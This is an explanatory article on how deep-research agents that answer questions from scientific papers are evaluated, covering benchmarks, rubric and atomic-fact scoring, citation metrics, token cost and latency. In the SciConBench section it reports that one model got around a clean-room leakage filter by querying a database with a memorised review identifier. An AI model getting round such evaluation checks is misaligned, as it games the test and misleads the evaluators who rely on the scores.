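# Evaluating deep-research agents on questions about scientific literature: answer quality, evidence, token cost and latency

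## How a research agent answers a question from papers

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches for papers, reads them and writes an answer with citations. Over many steps, it chooses what to search for and what to open next. These choices affect everything an evaluation looks at: the quality of the answer, the papers it cites, and the tokens and time used to produce it.

### The parts

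A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can use at a given moment: its instructions, the question, and the pages the system has loaded so far. For anything outside the window, the model has only what its parameters retain from training. That is a poor source for scientific papers, because training ends at a certain date and the model mixes remembered references with invented ones. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o made up 78 to 90% of its citations when asked to cite recent literature without a search tool. The figure is dated, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but invented citations like these are why builders gave models a way to search.

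Retrieval supplies the missing text by searching a corpus, the collection of papers available to the system, and copying the most relevant pieces into the context window. OpenScholar, built by Asai and colleagues, does this in the usual way. They split 45 million open-access papers into about 234 million passages of 250 words and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The system converts a question in the same way and picks the 100 passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It adds abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a search service for papers, and results from a web search. A second model then reads the question together with each passage, scores the match and passes on the best, with at most three passages from any one paper. The corpus limits which questions the system can answer from it. The version used in the tests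 held papers up to January 2023, so it could not, on its own, answer a question about anything later.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a service and its arguments in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model inside such a system is called its backbone model, and it can be replaced. For example, Asai and colleagues ran OpenScholar with the same search machinery on both their own small model and GPT-4o. Evaluators also use language models, called LLM judges, to grade answers or citations. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges that score a single run, choose the better of two, or pick the best from a larger set.

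### One question, two routes

*DeepXiv-SDK* (Qian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests its systems on questions like this one: what is the best score reported on a certain benchmark in the last month? A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The answer is a number, probably in one table cell of a paper that may be a week old.

A search-and-read pipeline sends the question, or keywords from it, to a general search engine. Qian and colleagues' baseline used Google Search and a service called Jina Reader, which converted the results to plain text. The context window first holds the instructions and the question, then the search results with their titles, links and short snippets, and then the full text of the papers. One example paper from Qian and colleagues is 23,311 tokens long. Five papers of that length would add 116,555 tokens, nearly all of them about something other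 than the score. A general engine also ranks all kinds of web pages, so blog posts and last year's preprints may take up places in the results.

Progressive access means reading a paper in stages and requesting more text only if the question is still unanswered. Qian and colleagues built an interface that gives agents this kind of access to nearly three million preprints. The agent can filter its search, for example by date range. For each paper it finds, it can request a header containing the title, abstract, date and a list of sections, each with a short summary and its length in tokens. It can then request a single section, and then the full text. In the example paper, the introduction takes 1,661 tokens, about a fourteenth of the paper.

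The table below shows how a run on the benchmark question might go with these tools. The run is made up, and its token counts are round-number guesses, except the count for the full text in step 5, which is the length of the example paper.

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | What enters the context window | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question sets a date range | Search for the benchmark's name, last 30 days | Ten titles with abstracts | 3,000 |
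| 2 | Four abstracts mention the benchmark | Headers of those four papers | Section lists, summaries, lengths | 4,000 |
| 3 | Only papers A and B have new scores; A's are in section 5 | Section 5 of paper A | A table with a best score of 71.4 | 3,000 |
| 4 | B may have a higher score | Section 4 of paper B | A table with a best score of 73.0, test set unclear | 3,000 |
| 5 | B's score counts only if it covers the full test set | Full text of paper B | An appendix showing that B used a subset | 23,311 |

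The agent then stops and answers 71.4, citing paper A. Its reads put 36,311 tokens into the context window, less than a third of what the pipeline loaded, and almost two thirds of those tokens came from the one full-text read. Without step 5, the run would have used far fewer tokens but given the wrong answer.

Staged reading depends on the quality of the summaries and section structure. A small language model generates the summaries in the headers, and a score that appears only in an appendix may be missing from all of them. About 8% of the papers in Qian and colleagues' collection have no usable section structure, so an agent can only read the opening of those papers or load them in full.

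The two routes differ in whether an agent or a fixed script picks the next step, and separately in how much text each read brings in. An agent can load whole papers at every step (Qian and colleagues call both sides of their comparison agent pipelines), and a fixed script can read by sections. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested the choice of steps separately. They compared their agent, PaperQA2, with a version that always searched once, gathered evidence and then wrote the answer. The fixed order gave significantly lower accuracy, which they attributed to the agent's freedom to search again with other keywords when the first search found little. But the agent's most accurate runs averaged only 1.26 searches a question, so a single search was enough for roughly three questions in four. The fixed sequence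 also left out the agent's tool for following citations, which may explain part of the gap.

### The record of a run

The pattern in the table, in which some reasoning leads to a tool call and the tool call to a response, goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between written thoughts and searches of Wikipedia. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context window and affects what the model writes next. *Time to REFLECT* puts the pattern into notation. A run is

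ξ = (q, τ, y),

where q is the question, y the final answer, and τ the sequence of steps between them. Step t consists of reasoning rₜ, a tool call cₜ and a tool response sₜ. Before step t the context window holds the question and all earlier steps. Leaving aside the fixed instructions, its length in tokens is

Lₜ = |q| + Σ (|rᵢ| + |cᵢ| + |sᵢ|), summed over i = 1, …, t − 1.

Tool responses usually account for most of the growth in the context window. The model also processes the whole window at every step, so a long page retrieved early adds to the token count of each later step unless the system shortens it. PaperQA2 shortens retrieved text by having a language model summarise each passage in relation to the question, and it uses only the best summaries to write the answer.

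*Time to REFLECT* separates process-level failures, which occur in the agent's steps, from outcome-level failures, which occur in its answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names several failures that could occur in the benchmark run. "Surface-level skimming" would be taking a score from a search snippet without opening the paper. "Premature stopping" would be answering 71.4 after step 3, with paper B still unread. "Observation neglect" would be ignoring the appendix when answering, even though it is already in the context window.

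An agent that stopped too early would have reached the right number here by luck, and grading only the answer would have missed the mistake. Yao and colleagues found real cases of flawed runs that ended in correct answers. They read 50 correct runs by hand for each of two methods, on questions that needed facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Invented reasoning or facts appeared in 14% of the correct runs when the model reasoned from memory, and in 6% when it could search. Those are seven runs and three runs, from a 2022 model, which is too few to tell how much searching helped.

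### From PaperQA2 to commercial products

Skarlinski and colleagues, most of them at FutureHouse, released PaperQA2 in September 2024. They tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 parsed an average of 14.5 papers per question. It was right on 85.2% of the questions it chose to answer and on 66.0% of all questions. People with doctorates or in doctoral programmes, given about a week and a cash incentive, scored 73.8% and 67.7% on the same two measures. OpenScholar followed in November 2024. It follows a more fixed sequence of steps than PaperQA2, but after a first draft the model writes up to three comments on its own answer and can request more passages to address them. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), 16 scientists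 preferred its answers to human-written ones 51% of the time. Asai and colleagues found that the share was 70% with GPT-4o as the backbone. These results come from 2024 models. By the time *Nature* published the OpenScholar paper in February 2026, its developers had built on it, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), in the report writer in Asta, the institute's research assistant, and in DR Tulu, which adds multi-step search.

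The commercial products started from the open web instead of a collection of papers. Google announced the first, Deep Research, on 11 December 2024 (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a version of its o3 model trained on browsing tasks, which took 5 to 30 minutes a question (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). By June, the survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) also listed Perplexity and Grok DeepSearch. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that such systems increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. A score for "OpenAI deep research" needs a date to identify the system tested, because companies change the models behind their product names. OpenAI's agent moved to GPT-5.2 after an update in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and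 Deep Research Max agents*, and in April Google introduced two new agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*).

### What an evaluator can observe

With an open system such as OpenScholar, whose code, models and index are public, anyone who runs it can store every query, passage and draft. They can also freeze the corpus so that a second run searches the same papers. The backbone model may still be closed, as it is when OpenScholar uses GPT-4o.

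A closed product gives the final answer and some of the steps. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, describes the output as a list of the model's calls (searches, pages opened, text looked up within a page, code run) followed by a message with inline citations. None of the output types in the guide contains the text of the web pages the model opened, so an evaluator who wants to know what entered the context window has to fetch those pages again, and they may have changed since. According to Google's documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, summaries of the reasoning are set to "none" by default, and without them a developer may receive only the final result.

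The research model may not receive the question as the evaluator wrote it. In ChatGPT, an intermediate model first asks the user for clarification, then rewrites the prompt in more detail and passes it to the research model. Neither step happens when developers call the research model directly through the programming interface, so the same model may receive different questions in the two settings. ChatGPT users also see less of the run than developers do, because OpenAI shows them a summary of the steps and sources in a sidebar.

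### Four measurements

Evaluators measure content (whether the answer is right and complete) and evidence (whether the cited papers support it). They also measure token use, its cost in dollars, and wall-clock latency, the time between sending the question and receiving the full answer. Google estimates that a typical run of its standard agent involves about 80 searches, uses 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, and costs one to three dollars. It expects most runs to finish within 20 minutes.

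An answer can be correct but cite the wrong source, as it would if it gave 71.4 and cited paper B. Skarlinski and colleagues saw this problem when experts checked encyclopedia-style articles about genes that their system had written. Of 23 statements whose citations did not support them, they classed 10 as attribution errors, where the citation was misplaced or too broad but another source in the article probably supported the claim. An answer can also be wrong even when all its citations support it, as would happen if the search in step 1 had missed a paper with a score of 75.

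The cost of an answer doesn't predict its quality either. PaperQA2's accuracy rose significantly as the number of passages it ranked and summarised increased from one to ten, but the gains tailed off between ten and thirty, even though each extra passage required another summary.

Cost and time also don't always rise together. The gene articles cost an average of $4.48 each, with a standard deviation of $1.02 (23% of the mean), and took an average of 492 seconds, with a standard deviation of 324 seconds (66% of the mean). Waiting for a slow web server adds time but uses no tokens. Calls that run in parallel each use tokens but add little time.

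## Questions and scores for the content of an answer

Content is easiest to score when a question has one short answer that anyone can look up. Most research questions are broader, so the evaluator first has to decide what a good answer should contain, and that decision affects which systems score well.

### Fixed answers

LitQA2, the test on which Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2 with people, consists of questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each question writer started from a paper published in the previous 36 months and wrote a question that needed some reasoning over the paper's main text. The wrong options had to be plausible, for example other genes discussed in the same paper. The writers tried drafts on ChatGPT and searched for them in Google Scholar, and they dropped any question that a person or an existing system could answer from another source.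 Ideally, the answer appears only once in the literature, so an evaluator can also check whether the system cited the right paper.

Each question includes the option "insufficient information", which lets a system decline to answer. If a test has N questions, and a system answers A of them and gets C right, then

coverage = A / N, precision = C / A, accuracy = C / N.

Accuracy equals coverage times precision, since C / N = (A / N) × (C / A). A system that answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 72 right has a coverage of 0.90, a precision of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. A system that answers all 100 and gets 72 right has the same accuracy, but it gives 28 wrong answers instead of 18. An evaluator can account for this difference by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of half a point, the first system scores 72 − 9 = 63 and the second scores 72 − 14 = 58.

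PaperQA2 and the people it was compared with had nearly the same accuracy, but PaperQA2 had higher precision, which is what "superhuman" in the paper's title refers to on this test. Dividing accuracy by precision gives a coverage of roughly 77% for PaperQA2 and 92% for the people, so the people attempted more questions, probably including some they were unsure about. They had a reason to guess, because they earned a bonus for each correct answer and the payment scheme had no deduction for wrong ones.

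Multiple choice makes grading easy, but it lets a system guess, and the options suggest what to search for. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes an open form of LitQA2, in which the system must write the answer or abstain. GPT-4o judges whether the response contains the reference answer or a clear paraphrase of it. This version has 91 questions, all based on papers with full text in Europe PMC, a free search engine for the life sciences. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 with different sources of evidence. Librarian is the paper's own search layer on top of Europe PMC.

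| Evidence | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Librarian | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 answered every question from memory and got fewer than a fifth right, which confirms that the questions need a search. The difference between web search and Librarian is less certain, because it is about eight questions on a test so small that each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of around nine points. The choice of questions also guarantees that every answer is in the collection Librarian searches.

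Accuracy alone can hide a real change in behaviour. On four other sets of biology tasks in *EMBL AI Librarian*, Librarian raised GPT-4o's average precision from 49.0% to 54.0% and lowered its coverage from 70.2% to 64.8%. The model guessed less and was right more often when it did answer, yet its accuracy stayed at about 35%. (The runs with Librarian used only the public part of the tasks, about 80% of them, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable.)

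In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) dropped multiple choice altogether. Their LitQA3 has 168 open questions, some reworded from LitQA2 but most new. Across the task types that LABBench2 shares with its predecessor, models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower. It isn't clear how much of this drop came from removing the answer options, because Laurent and colleagues also wrote harder questions and made models find more of the material themselves.

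A "LitQA2 score" can refer to several different tests. Skarlinski and colleagues used 248 questions. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for research agents, started from a 199-question version and kept the 85 questions whose source paper was in its corpus. It reports accuracy without precision, so its scores don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers.

Comparing a system's answer with a fixed answer also doesn't show how the system arrived at it. *LitTraceQA* (2026) separately scores the paper the system found, the evidence it located there and the answer it gave. A question counts as a joint success only if all three are right. If each part is right on 80% of questions, joint success can range from 40% to 80%, depending on how often the errors occur on the same questions. In another setting, the model receives the right papers at the start, which helps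 an evaluator distinguish search errors from reading errors.

### Rubrics

A question such as "How is diversity typically evaluated in recommendation systems?" has many acceptable answers. ScholarQA-CS2, the long-answer test in AstaBench, has 100 questions of this kind. Bragg and colleagues began with 8,000 queries that people had typed into OpenSciLM, a public website running OpenScholar. A language model selected about 3,500 that were clear research requests in English about computer science. The team then drew 200 of these at random and chose the final 100 by hand. The questions therefore come from real users, but they cover only one field and come from people who already use such tools.

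An earlier version of the test relied on lists of required points written by two annotators, so a system could score higher by matching their preferences. For ScholarQA-CS2, Bragg and colleagues built the rubrics from the answers of ten systems. Eight were research tools, including OpenAI Deep Research, Elicit and Perplexity, and two were language models without search. An LLM judge extracted the main points from each answer and labelled them "answer critical" or "valuable". It then grouped points with similar meanings, and each group became one rubric item.

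To grade an answer, the judge gives each item a score s of 0 (missing), 1 (partly covered) or 2 (fully covered). Critical items have a weight w of 2 and valuable items a weight of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1,

answer coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ).

This is the share of the rubric that an answer covers, unlike coverage in LitQA2, which is the share of questions a system answers.

Suppose the rubric for the diversity question has two critical items, how different the recommended items are from one another and how diversity trades off against accuracy. It also has two valuable items, how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends and what users report in surveys. An answer explains the first item fully, touches on the trade-off, explains catalogue coverage fully and leaves out surveys. Its answer coverage is

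(2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 + 1×0) / (2×6) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

The final score is the unweighted average of four sub-scores: answer coverage, answer relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation recall and citation precision. If the last three are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, the example scores (0.67 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85) / 4 ≈ 0.80.

Only a quarter of this total depends on the rubric. If the answer contained none of the four points but kept its other sub-scores, it would still score 0.64. Anyone comparing systems on content should therefore look at answer coverage separately.

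Building a rubric from the answers of the systems under test could favour those systems. To measure this, Bragg and colleagues rebuilt the rubrics five times, each time leaving out the answers of one of five strong systems. Three of these systems lost an average of 2.5 points when their own answers were missing. OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity lost less than one point, which could be chance. With rubrics built from only four systems, the average loss was 5 points. The team collected the answers before 24 June 2025, so the rubrics also leave out the answers of every newer system. A gap of two or three points between a 2026 system and one of the original ten may therefore come from the rubric alone.

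A correct point that all ten systems missed earns no credit, however important it is. Answer coverage also includes no separate check that a point is true, so if several of the ten systems made the same mistake, it could end up in the rubric and later systems would get credit for repeating it.

Longer answers probably score higher, because an extra paragraph can satisfy another rubric item and lowers no sub-score as long as it is relevant and well cited. Style has little effect, because no sub-score measures flow or structure. The experts who checked the test, however, considered both when they ranked answers from six systems. Their ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.467 with the automatic one, which means that the two agreed on the order of 11 of 15 pairs of systems. Three of the four disagreements involved Elicit, whose answers the experts consistently disliked. Without Elicit, the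 correlation was 0.800, or agreement on 9 of 10 pairs.

### Atomic facts

In medicine, an evaluator can often take the required content from an expert review. A Cochrane review collects the studies on one clinical question, assesses their quality and ends with a paragraph of conclusions. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned these reviews into SciConBench, a benchmark that had 9,214 questions by October 2026. A GPT-5 model rewrites each review's objective as a question, for example about the benefits and risks of medical treatment before surgery for uterine fibroids. The review's conclusions are the reference answer.

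Medical students checked 100 of the questions and found 92 faithful to the review. In one of the faulty ones, the model had turned a note about keeping the review up to date into part of a question about stem-cell injections for the knee.

The scoring works on atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. "The drug reduces pain but causes nausea" contains two. A language model splits both the generated conclusion and the reference into such facts and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. It then removes duplicates and facts that don't bear on the question. Next, an LLM judge labels every fact in the generated conclusion as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. With n facts, of which S are supported and K contradicted,

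factual precision = (S / n) × (1 − K / n).

A contradiction lowers this score twice, because it isn't a supported fact and it also reduces the second factor. Recall goes in the other direction. If the reference conclusion has m facts and the generated one covers G of them,

factual recall = G / m.

The overall score, factual F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a conclusion has ten facts, six supported and two contradicted, and covers three of the eight reference facts. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, its recall is 0.375 and its F1 is about 0.42.

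An agent with web access can find the Cochrane review itself and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore tested the systems both with open access and in a "clean room", where a filter removes such leaks. The filter blocks search results that come from Cochrane's website, have "cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review in their title, or appeared after the review in question. It also blocks any web page that contains the word "cochrane" or that review's title. To rule out memorised answers, they used only the 268 reviews published after the training data of all the tested models ended. The table shows factual F1 for six of the eight systems.

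| System | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Perplexity sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

All eight systems scored lower in the clean room, where a filter blocked some pages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, web access raised the score by 0.091 and the filter lowered it by 0.085, removing nearly all the benefit of searching. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with filtered search than with no search, apparently because they used the remaining evidence badly.

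Part of the drop occurs because the filter also blocks some legitimate evidence, such as a clinical study that mentions a Cochrane method, but this effect seems small. In a hand check of 150 search results and pages, about 93% of the blocked items were real leaks, and the filter caught about 97% of all leaks. Agents can also get around the filter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved one review by entering an identifier it had memorised into a database, and Jung and colleagues then closed that route.

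The systems in the table date from 2025. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a clean-room F1 of 0.411, and no model scored above 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. The project's online dashboard, SciConBench, tracks new models on each month's new questions and on a fixed core set. The core set measures progress better because a rise in its scores can't come from a change in the questions.

A true statement counts as unsupported if it isn't in the review, and a sensible summary loses recall whenever it omits something the reviewers chose to mention, so an F1 of 0.411 does not mean that 59% of the answer is wrong. Submitting the review's own conclusions as the answer gives 0.95, so the scoring itself accounts for little of the loss. But no doctors have answered the same questions independently, so the score a careful human summary would get is unknown. The contradictions are stronger evidence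 of error than the F1 score. Depending on the system and setting, 44.8% to 84.0% of generated conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

Longer conclusions generally had higher recall and lower precision, with no gain in F1. GPT-5.1 had the highest clean-room recall in the original comparison (0.408) but a precision of only 0.294. Length therefore affects F1 less than it would affect a score that measures only coverage.

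Scoring every fact by hand would be very slow. The doctors who labelled facts for Jung and colleagues took an average of six minutes per fact. At that rate, checking a conclusion with 24 facts for precision alone takes almost two and a half hours, and checking 268 such conclusions takes over 640 hours for a single system. Automatic fact extraction costs $0.13 per conclusion, or about $35 for all 268. The team cut the cost from $0.35 per conclusion by moving the simpler steps to a smaller model. The judge's calls cost extra, but they go to a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, which agreed with the doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

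### Human texts and human votes

Most fields have no equivalent of Cochrane reviews, but many research papers have a related-work section. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses these sections as reference answers. Each system receives the abstract of a recent preprint accepted at a conference and writes the paper's related-work section. The main test used 63 papers from April to June 2025, whose related-work sections cite 23 works on average. All systems searched the same preprint archive, and a date filter removed anything newer than the paper. A later set has 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas.

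Two of the seven metrics concern the text. For nugget coverage, a language model lists the essential facts, or nuggets, in the human-written section and checks what share of them appears in the generated one. For organisation, a language model compares the two sections, in varying order, and the score is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the generated one. The other five metrics concern sources and citations. The overall score is the geometric mean of all seven.

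In these 2025 results, OpenAI's research agent had the highest overall score, 0.309. Its text beat the human one on organisation in 86% of comparisons, so a judge that looked only at the writing would have ranked it above the human authors. However, it contained only 39% of the nuggets.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to a single low value, and one such value decides first place here. DeepScholar-ref, the open pipeline that Patel and colleagues built for comparison, had a geometric mean of 0.285 when it ran on GPT-4.1 and o3. Its nugget coverage was 0.384, almost the same as the OpenAI agent's 0.392. But it scored only 0.007 on document importance, where the OpenAI agent scored 0.124. This metric compares how often other papers cite the chosen sources with how often they cite the human authors' sources. Without it, DeepScholar-ref would rank above OpenAI's agent, with a geometric mean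 of 0.53 across the other six metrics compared with 0.36.

Using a single reference text also distorts the scores. When Patel and colleagues gave a version of their pipeline the most important references from the human section, its nugget coverage rose from 0.307 to 0.528 at best. They take this as evidence that systems fail to bring out key facts even when they have the right papers. That may be true, but the human authors chose their facts with the whole paper in mind, while the system saw only the abstract. The human text scores 1.000 by definition. Scoring a second expert's section, written from the same abstract, would show how many of the missing nuggets reflect the writer's choice, but the benchmark has only one human text per paper.

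Pairwise voting needs no reference answer. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where a researcher enters a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen language models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026, from an initial group of 102 researchers. About a third of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and a quarter asked about the state of the art in an area.

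Zhao and colleagues convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength βᵢ. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

A fitting procedure finds the strengths that best match all the recorded votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The published ratings follow the style of chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead conventionally means odds of ten to one. In January 2026, o3 led with 1151 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1126. On the conventional scale, o3 would win about 54% of its encounters with Claude Opus 4.1 and about 86% of those with Llama 4 Scout, which was last with 830. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

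Voters may prefer an answer because of its appearance. To reduce this effect, Zhao and colleagues instructed the models to write plain text and had another model make the formatting uniform. They also added the answers' length and citations to the Bradley–Terry formula to test whether these predicted the winner after accounting for the models' strengths. Longer answers still had an advantage, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general questions, and 0.33 on Search Arena, which compares models with web search. The coefficient doesn't show whether voters preferred length itself or the fuller explanations that longer answers may give.

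On SciArena, the number of citations had little effect on whether an answer won (coefficient 0.039). Citations that supported the text made a win more likely (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely (−0.154). On Search Arena, both kinds made a win more likely. SciArena's voters therefore seem to have paid some attention to whether the sources supported the claims.

Experts still disagree. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. People who judged their own pairs again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Much of the disagreement between experts thus comes from stable differences in what they value, so votes from a different group of researchers could produce a different ranking.

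SciArena's ratings measure how well a model writes from given sources, so they don't test research agents. One fixed search process finds 30 passages for each question, and both of the models being compared write their answers from them. Zhao and colleagues wanted to include the deep-research products of OpenAI and Google but couldn't because of usage limits and missing programming interfaces. The ratings are also purely relative. Voters chose "both bad" in only about 3% of cases, but if the search misses a crucial paper, both answers are likely to omit it and one of them can still win the vote.

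## Scoring the link between claims and papers

A citation lets the reader check a claim, but the claim may still fail the check. Evaluators can ask five questions about a citation, and most citation scores cover only one or two of them. The table applies the questions to the made-up benchmark run, where the right answer was 71.4, from paper A, and paper B's 73.0 came from a subset of the test.

| Question | How an evaluator can check | How the benchmark answer could fail |
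|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | Look up its title, authors and year | It cites a paper that nobody wrote |
| Does the paper support the claim? | Compare the claim with the cited text | It gives 71.4 but cites paper B |
| Is the claim true? | Compare it with other evidence | It gives 73.0 as the best score and cites paper B, whose table contains that number |
| Did the agent find the important papers? | Compare its references with an expert's list | The search missed a paper with a score of 75 |
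| Did the agent use the source it cites? | Read the log of the run | The agent took 71.4 from a blog post and added paper A afterwards |

### Testing support step by step

Most citation scores measure whether the cited paper supports the claim. Asai and colleagues score citations this way in ScholarQABench, the benchmark they built to test OpenScholar, and other evaluators use roughly the same method.

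1. **Split the answer into statements.** In ScholarQABench, each sentence is one statement. A sentence that makes two claims therefore passes only if the cited text supports both.

2. **Decide which statements need a citation.** Asai and colleagues drop sentences shorter than 50 characters, because many of these are headings. The rule is crude. "Paper A reports a best score of 71.4." has 37 characters, so it would drop out of the score even though it is the answer to the question. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, have a language model decide for each sentence instead.

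3. **Fetch the cited text.** Each reference number in a ScholarQABench answer points to a passage that the system received from its search. Asai and colleagues couldn't score Perplexity's citations because its website didn't show these passages. For models without a search tool, they looked up the titles that the model listed and used the abstracts of the papers that existed.

4. **Test whether the text supports the statement.** A small language model trained for this task compares the two. It can find that the text supports the statement, contradicts it, or doesn't contain enough information to tell.

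5. **Aggregate the results.** Three scores summarise the answer:

citation recall = statements that their citations support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that are relevant and needed / all citations

citation F1 = the harmonic mean of citation precision and citation recall

Asai and colleagues take their definition of "relevant and needed" from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. A citation fails if it doesn't support the statement by itself and removing it wouldn't weaken the support from the other citations. Two papers both pass if each supports the whole statement, or if each supports a different half of it.

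Suppose an answer has ten statements that need a citation and 12 citations in total. One statement has no citation, and another cites a paper that doesn't support it. The remaining eight have support. Five of them cite a single paper, one cites two papers that each cover half of the claim, and two cite a good paper plus an irrelevant one. Citation recall is 8/10 = 0.80. The relevant and needed citations number 5 + 2 + 2 = 9, so citation precision is 9/12 = 0.75, and

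citation F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77.

Deleting the two unsupported statements would raise recall to 1.00, precision to 9/11 ≈ 0.82 and F1 to 0.90. But it might make the answer worse, since a deleted statement could have been true and important. A cautious system that writes little can therefore get a high citation score. In Asai and colleagues' tests, PaperQA2 had higher citation precision than either human experts or OpenScholar with its own small model, but its answers were often brief and cited fewer papers.

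Citation scores and content scores can also rank systems differently. On the computer science questions in ScholarQABench in 2024, OpenScholar had a higher citation F1 with its small model than with GPT-4o (47.9 against 39.5 out of 100), but a lower score for correctness of content (51.1 against 57.7). *EMBL AI Librarian* has since reported citation F1 scores of 73.8 to 79.4 on other parts of the benchmark.

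A very low citation score can have more than one cause. Without a search tool, GPT-4o's citation F1 was between 0 and 0.7. Many of the papers it listed didn't exist, but a real paper also failed if its abstract left out the relevant finding. To measure how often a model invents papers, an evaluator has to count the nonexistent ones separately.

### Counting supported citations

Evaluators can also start from the citations instead of the statements, as *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does. Its 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, cover 22 subject areas and draw on the whole web. An LLM judge extracts statements from each report, each paired with the web address it cites. If several statements with the same address describe the same fact, the judge keeps one. The evaluators then download the text of each cited page, and the judge decides whether it supports the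 statement.

If the report for task t has Nₜ pairs, of which Sₜ pass, then

citation accuracy = the average of Sₜ / Nₜ over all tasks,

effective citations = the average of Sₜ over all tasks.

A report with no citations gets an accuracy of zero for its task. Each task has equal weight in the average, so a report with two citations counts as much as one with 200.

Under this method, the worked example has 12 pairs, assuming that no two describe the same fact. Seven pass: the five single citations, and the good citation for each of the two claims that also have a bad one. The two papers that each cover half of a claim now both fail, because the judge evaluates each page separately. Citation accuracy is 7/12 ≈ 0.58, compared with a citation precision of 0.75 for the same answer. The uncited statement doesn't count, and adding 50 more uncited claims would leave citation accuracy at 0.58 but lower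 citation recall from 0.80 to 8/60 ≈ 0.13.

The table shows results for some of the systems that Du and colleagues tested in April and May 2025. The last column is estimated by dividing the average number of supported pairs by citation accuracy, then subtracting that average.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
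| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 | 1 |

All of these products have changed since, so the table is weak evidence of their current quality, but it illustrates why an evaluator needs both numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy in the table but gave about ten supported statements. Gemini's agent gave 11 times as many, along with roughly 25 unsupported ones that a reader would have to catch.

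A correct citation can also fail because the page has changed since the run or is now behind a paywall. Hirsch and colleagues, who test open systems, avoid this by taking the page text from the run's log. They also use the log to discard any URL the agent never retrieved.

### Exact text or similar meaning

Some systems must quote the passage they rely on, so ordinary software can check whether the quotation is genuine. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) builds a benchmark around this check, with 6,211 questions drawn from 494 open-access papers in eight fields. Each question is about a single paper.

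The simplest check is to search for the quotation in the paper's text, character by character. This rejects many correct quotations, because software that extracts text from PDF files introduces errors. It may leave a hyphen where a word ran over a line, put a space in the middle of a word or turn the letters "fi" into a single symbol. A correct quotation containing "classification" then fails to match if the extracted text has "classi- fication".

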